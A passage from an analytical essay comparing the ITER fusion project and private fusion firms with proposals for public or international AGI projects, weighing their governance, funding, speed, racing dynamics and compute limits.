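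CFS also used research that governments had funded to design ITER. Its predictions for SPARC rest largely on the *ITER Physics Basis*, a collection of results and formulas from tokamaks around the world. Without it, CFS might have had to build a series of smaller machines to learn how performance changes with size and magnetic field. Scientists from three US national laboratories helped write the SPARC paper, and by 2025 CFS was working with 13 of the Department of Energy's 17 laboratories.

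ITER now also shares its engineering experience. ITER's *Birth of a truly global fusion community* reports that about 350 people registered for the first ITER workshop for private companies, in May 2024, and that Barabaschi told them, "Our project is useful to all of you". Alex Creely of CFS, the lead author of the SPARC paper, spoke there. ITER held a third workshop in April 2026. Attendance shows that the companies are interested, but it's hard to tell how much time or money the workshops have saved them.

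The companies also want more public money. Mumgaard told Congress that the leading ones were at "the absolute edge" of what venture capital could fund. He supported a call from the industry's trade body and others for a single payment of $10 billion, almost as much as the $10.6 billion all private fusion companies had raised by then. He also asked for about $2 billion for an existing programme that pays companies for reaching agreed milestones, and up to $3 billion towards the first two or three demonstration plants.

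Mumgaard compared the milestone programme to the NASA programme that helped SpaceX. The comparison is imperfect because governments had been launching rockets for decades before NASA paid companies to do it, whereas nobody has yet run a fusion power plant. A more general argument for public research is that a company has good reason to study the materials and magnets its own design needs, but little reason to test alternatives or publish what it learns. If its design fails, other companies may have to start again.

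In *Nuclear fusion will change the world*, Matthew Hole, a fusion physicist who founded the Australian ITER Forum, predicts that many of the companies promising power within a few years will go bankrupt. He worries that their collapse could also destroy support for public research. He expects ITER to be the first to sustain a burning plasma, which is plausible because SPARC's full-power pulses should last only about 10 seconds.

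### The next public dollar

The companies have relied on public research, but this does not show that governments should build another ITER. C-Mod was a modest national experiment. ITER has not yet made a plasma, so the physics that CFS took from it came from design studies and older tokamaks. Most of the money spent on ITER has gone into construction, which has so far helped the private companies much less.

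Large projects can also take money from small ones. In 2012 the Obama administration proposed closing C-Mod while asking Congress for more money for ITER. Two years later Senator Dianne Feinstein, who chaired the subcommittee that funded both, said the ITER money "could much better be spent elsewhere". Heninger doubts that a big new government tokamak would be the best way to support fusion now.

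Whether to finish ITER is a separate question from whether it should have been started. Robert Hirsch, who once ran the US fusion programme and has long criticised tokamaks, said in 2023 that ITER should never have happened but that its members could not abandon it. The case for finishing is stronger now because the magnets are complete and assembly is on schedule.

Mumgaard and Barabaschi have both asked for new public facilities to test materials and the technology for breeding tritium, which every company planning to burn tritium will need. These facilities would cost far less than another ITER, and a single country could build them.

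## What the fusion record implies for a public AI project

ITER seems to have lost years because its seven members divided the work and gave its director-general too little power. Someone who accepts this might want governments to leave advanced AI to companies, or might want them to organise a public project differently from ITER, protect it from competition, or give it a job in which it has no competitors. Defenders of each position mostly argue from precedents other than fusion.

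### Working through companies

The philosopher Nick Bostrom sets out the case for companies in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), which proposes that one or more corporations develop AGI and sell shares to people and governments all over the world. The host government would regulate the companies and promise not to seize them. He describes the model as close to the status quo. In one version, a single American company would issue several classes of share. Anyone could buy a claim on the profits, but the shares with the most votes would go to founders and to citizens of countries that accepted a framework for responsible AI. Rival governments could invest too, perhaps up to 20 per cent each.

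Bostrom's objections to a CERN for AGI are mostly practical. Governments would have to find enormous sums and negotiate a new organisation. Staff from many countries, some perhaps with diplomatic protection, would make it hard to prevent espionage. He also doubts that such a body could develop AI as fast as a company. These objections are stronger if AGI is near, because AI companies and the corporate law that governs them already exist.

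Bostrom also argues that shareholding would be fairer than it sounds. A project that the United States nationalised would exclude the 95.8 per cent of people who live elsewhere. He estimates that the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and 1 when one person has everything, is roughly 0.90–0.92 for share ownership worldwide. It would be 0.96 for a project in which all Americans had equal stakes and nobody else had one. This argument applies only to a national project, since an international one could easily distribute stakes more equally than either.

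The main objection is that competing companies would race, and one that paused to test its safeguards might lose its lead to a less careful rival. Bostrom replies that a government could license one company and ban the rest, but this would remove the competition that is supposed to make companies quick. He also admits that China might be more willing to close its own projects for a jointly owned body than for an American corporation.

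### A public project with a different design

*Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025), published by the think tank CFG, is a detailed plan for a European project modelled on ARPA, the American defence research agency that created the forerunner of the internet. Each programme director would spend three months refining an idea with a panel of experts, then have five to seven years to pursue it, with wide freedom to award grants and choose partners. The plan allows for the possibility that only a tenth of the programmes would meet their goals. In-house teams would do the most sensitive work and train the largest models.

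This design avoids some of ITER's problems. Governments would sit on the board and decide strategy, with votes weighted partly by how much they had paid, but the executive director would choose the senior staff and run daily operations. The project would be a "joint undertaking", a kind of public-private body that EU law already allows, so it would not need a treaty. EuroHPC, the joint undertaking for Europe's supercomputers, started work ten months after its proposal.

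EuroHPC started quickly, but the EU's auditors found that it had trouble recruiting and had reached only 36 staff in 2023. Petropoulos and colleagues also want to spread some of the research around Europe so that more members benefit, and a similar wish led ITER's members to divide up its magnets. Funding is another weakness of the plan, because AI chips last about four years and the €30–35 billion that CFG asks for would cover only the first three.

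William MacAskill, a philosopher at the research group Forethought, prefers the example of Intelsat, the intergovernmental body that built the first global network of communications satellites. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), which he wrote with Rose Hadshar, describes how the United States and its allies signed an interim agreement in 1964, launched the first satellite just a year later and had coverage of every continent by 1969. Members' companies competed for the contracts and received work in proportion to their country's investment only if their price and quality were competitive. ITER's members, by contrast, contribute parts so that their own industries can learn to make them.

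Intelsat shows that an international project can be fast, but it had advantages that ITER lacked. The United States already had the technology, began with about 60 per cent of the votes, and had set up a company to manage the system. That company had ordered the first satellite before the other countries signed. AGI is probably between the two cases, because companies can train frontier models but nobody knows exactly what further work AGI will need.

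In Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), MacAskill adapts the model as "Intelsat for AGI". Votes would depend on equity, and the United States would have 52 per cent, enough to take most decisions alone. Major decisions, such as what goals to give the models and when to release them, would need two thirds of the votes and two thirds of the founding members. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, plus four countries important to chipmaking: the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The project would hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, and pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than the companies would otherwise attempt.

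MacAskill concedes that an international project would be more bureaucratic than one run by the United States alone, and that it could end up "falling behind competitors". Bureaucracy is also one of his main reasons for hesitating to prefer such a project to well-regulated companies. Hiring the leading companies would reduce the risk of falling behind, since the project would start with their staff and methods. But governments would still have to approve some decisions that the companies now make themselves.

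### Banning the competition

The members of MacAskill's project would also agree to ban frontier training outside it, and the consortium proposed in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* would seek a global ban. If such a ban held, the project's speed would matter much less. MAGIC depends on this because it would begin with models no more capable than existing ones, try to make them provably safe, and stop if it failed. The paper accepts that its safer designs would lose in open competition.

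The difficulty is enforcement. The 2023 MAGIC proposal suggested limiting training runs to 10²⁴ computing operations and having signatory countries make cloud companies refuse larger ones. It did not address how to get such a law passed. The limit would also have to fall over time, because researchers keep finding ways to reach the same performance with less computing. Ho and colleagues cite estimates that the amount needed falls about tenfold every two years.

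The MAGIC paper mentions ITER in a footnote as a machine so expensive and complex that no single nation could replicate it. Stronger magnets have let CFS aim for a similar Q with SPARC, a different machine with about 2 per cent of ITER's plasma volume. A 2006 ban on private tokamaks above a certain size would probably not have covered SPARC. A limit on computing could fail in the same way if someone found a much more efficient way to train AI.

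Countries outside the agreement are the other difficulty. MacAskill would offer countries that stopped frontier training cheap access to the project's models, a share of the equity and a promise not to use AI against their sovereignty. Countries that refused would lose all AI-related trade. He would encourage China to join, but not as a founder, because he presumes that the United States would object. Intelsat also had a rival, Intersputnik, which the Soviet Union launched in 1971, but it stayed small and Intelsat kept a near-monopoly of international satellite communications for over a decade. Unlike Intersputnik, a small AI project that ignored safety might do a great deal of harm.

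Haydn Belfield, a Cambridge researcher, doubts that ITER is a good precedent. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, he proposes a partnership of the United States, its allies and companies, and notes a "serious disanalogy" with ITER, CERN and the International Space Station. Rivals could join those projects because they had little military use, whereas frontier AI has a great deal. Belfield considers a joint project between the United States and China neither feasible nor desirable. He compares private, national and allied projects on seven qualities. The allied project comes first on five, including safety, but second on security and last on feasibility.

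Belfield's preferred precedent is the F-35 fighter, which Lockheed Martin builds for the United States and several allies that share the cost. He acknowledges that the F-35 is itself notorious for delays and overspending.

### A safety centre

The AI Safety Project that Ho and colleagues modelled on ITER and CERN could succeed without training the best model. It would still need access to other people's models, and the level of access would depend on the research. Researchers can often test a model for dangerous abilities remotely, using it much as a customer would. To study how a model works internally, they need its weights, the numbers that training produces, though not necessarily those of the newest model. Companies would worry about someone copying the weights. Ho and colleagues suggest limiting the project's membership and dividing up sensitive information. They also suggest joint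 appointments, so that safety researchers could work for the project without leaving their labs.

Fusion companies took physics and designs from public laboratories that had strong reasons to share them. An AI safety centre would need something that companies have good commercial reasons to withhold, so it would probably need a contract with them or a law compelling them to provide it.

A safety centre would also have to be set up fairly quickly. Ho and colleagues remarked in 2023 that the previous year's frontier models were already outdated. A centre that took as long to set up as ITER did would miss many generations of models.

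### Money

The auditors put Europe's share of ITER at €25.8 billion, about twice what private fusion companies have raised in total. In AI, by contrast, the companies have far more money than the European project that CFG proposes would have. Petropoulos and colleagues report that Microsoft planned to spend $80 billion on infrastructure in 2025. OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank had also announced a joint venture, Stargate, to invest $100 billion in American data centres, though it had not yet secured the money. CFG proposes €30–35 billion over three years, or about €10–12 billion a year, which is roughly a seventh of Microsoft's planned spending.

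The comparison exaggerates the gap, because some of Microsoft's spending pays for ordinary cloud computing and for chips that run AI models for customers rather than train them. But CFG's budget would not all go on training either. About €25 billion of it is for data centres, which would also have to serve the project's other research. ITER fell behind schedule even though it had more money than its private rivals. A European AI project that competed with the labs would probably start with less money than they have, so it could lose even if it avoided all of ITER's mistakes.

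The AI and fusion industries used to look more alike. Using 2023 figures, Heninger's *Commonwealth Fusion Systems is the Same Scale as OpenAI* counted 770 employees at OpenAI and more than 600 at CFS. OpenAI had received about five times as much money, mostly from one Microsoft investment, but when it was CFS's age it had raised less than CFS had. Heninger took this as some evidence that investors did not value AI and fusion very differently. That no longer holds. CFS has raised $4 billion in total, while OpenAI announced a single funding round of up to $40 billion in March 2025.

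### Cooperation and racing

Heninger's argument that racing is a choice rests partly on how CFS treats other fusion companies. CFS supplies them with its superconducting tape, the industry's most important new material, even though some of them hope to build competing power plants. AI labs, by contrast, keep their main technical advances to themselves and talk openly about beating each other. If Heninger is right, AI companies could choose to share more with each other, or with a public project, without a ban forcing them to.

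Several readers thought AI and fusion companies had different incentives. One argued that AI may be winner-take-all, because a company whose AI speeds up its own research could get too far ahead for anyone to catch up. Another pointed out that a fusion company can still do well if a competitor opens the first commercial plant five years earlier. Heninger replied that nobody knows whether AI will improve itself in this way, and that very cheap fusion might transform the economy as the industrial revolution did.

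A third reader observed that AI researchers had cooperated too, until many of them concluded from the language model GPT-3 in 2020 that their goals were within reach. Fusion has not yet had such a moment. Heninger predicted that after SPARC passes a Q of 5, CFS will still be supplying tape to at least three other start-ups, or planning to. SPARC may therefore provide a good test of whether cooperation survives success within a few years. The cooperation is already partly commercial. When Heninger asked someone from CFS what the company would do if a stellarator worked better than its tokamak, the person replied, "We'd probably buy them."

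The readers seem to have the stronger argument. Fusion companies can be generous because the electricity market is large enough for many of them, while AI companies do not expect their own market to support many companies.

### Delay and safety

A late fusion plant loses its owners money and means the world burns fossil fuels for longer, but a company that releases a powerful AI system too early may harm people who never used it. Brundage argues that because everyone is exposed to this risk, the most dangerous AI should be accountable to all of humanity, not just to a company's shareholders or one country's citizens. He also thinks a single project far ahead of the others could spend more time on safety. MacAskill believes that being able to pause for even a few months could be hugely valuable.

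Both therefore call for a project that moves quickly at first so that it can slow down later. Being overtaken would hurt such a project more than it hurts ITER. ITER can still do useful experiments if SPARC reaches a Q above 1 first, but an AI project that is overtaken loses the lead it needs to slow down.

A project can be slow without being careful. The French nuclear regulator stopped ITER's assembly over its radiation shielding in order to protect people, but the delays from cracked pipes and from arguments about who should pay for design changes made nobody safer. A public AI project with the same weaknesses might be both late and unsafe, and MacAskill lists an AI takeover caused by incompetence among the possible results of bureaucracy.

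### How long an agreement would take

Twenty-one years passed between Gorbachev's proposal and the ITER agreement. If governments proposed an AI project today and took as long to reach an agreement, they would have one in 2047.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects AI to outperform the best human AI researchers long before then. The researcher Ege Erdil expects full automation to take considerably longer.

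If the AI Futures Project is right, a treaty that took as long as ITER's would come years after the AI it was meant to govern. Slower AI progress would leave more time, but the members would still have to build the project's data centres after signing.

Governments can move faster than this. Congress passed the law that led to Intelsat in 1962, and the first members signed two years later, partly because they kept the group small and accepted temporary terms. The permanent agreement did not take effect until 1973. MacAskill's draft treaty copies this method, leaving the final terms until five years after AGI or 2045, whichever comes first. But if the AI Futures Project is right, even two years of negotiation could be too long, and Bostrom's proposal to work with existing companies becomes much more attractive.

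### Public AI projects in 2026

Bostrom wrote in 2025 that no international organisation was running a frontier AI project and that no national government was publicly known to be. Europe's largest public effort is a plan for computing centres. In July 2026 the EU invited bids to build up to seven "AI gigafactories", at a total cost of about €30 billion. The EU and its member states aim to provide just over €10 billion and hope private investors will add another €20 billion, according to Telecompaper's *EU opens tender for EUR 10 bln in funding for AI gigafactories*. The $11.4 billion in ABC News' *EU lays out $11.4B for 7 AI gigafactories* (2026) is the public part only. Stan (2026), in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’*, reported that only about €1 billion was committed and that the chips would be American.

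Even the full €30 billion would be less than half of what Microsoft planned to spend on infrastructure in 2025. The gigafactories are also meant to supply computing power to AI developers, so they would not by themselves give Europe a frontier model.

Switzerland has trained a public model. Two universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released Apertus in September 2025, along with its training data and methods. The larger version has 70 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in the model, and learned from about 15 trillion tokens, or fragments of text. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter per token:

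6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) ≈ 6 × 10²⁴ operations

That is six times the limit the MAGIC paper proposed, but only about a third of the 2 × 10²⁵ operations Belfield gives for OpenAI's GPT-4, which came out two and a half years before Apertus.

In 2024 Belfield put the threshold for a frontier training run at 10²⁶ operations, about 16 times as many as were used to train Apertus. Apertus had different aims, including openness and support for more than a thousand languages, so it would be unfair to call it a failed competitor. Switzerland built it without having to negotiate with other governments, so it probably trails the frontier more because of money and aims than because of disputes like those that delayed ITER.
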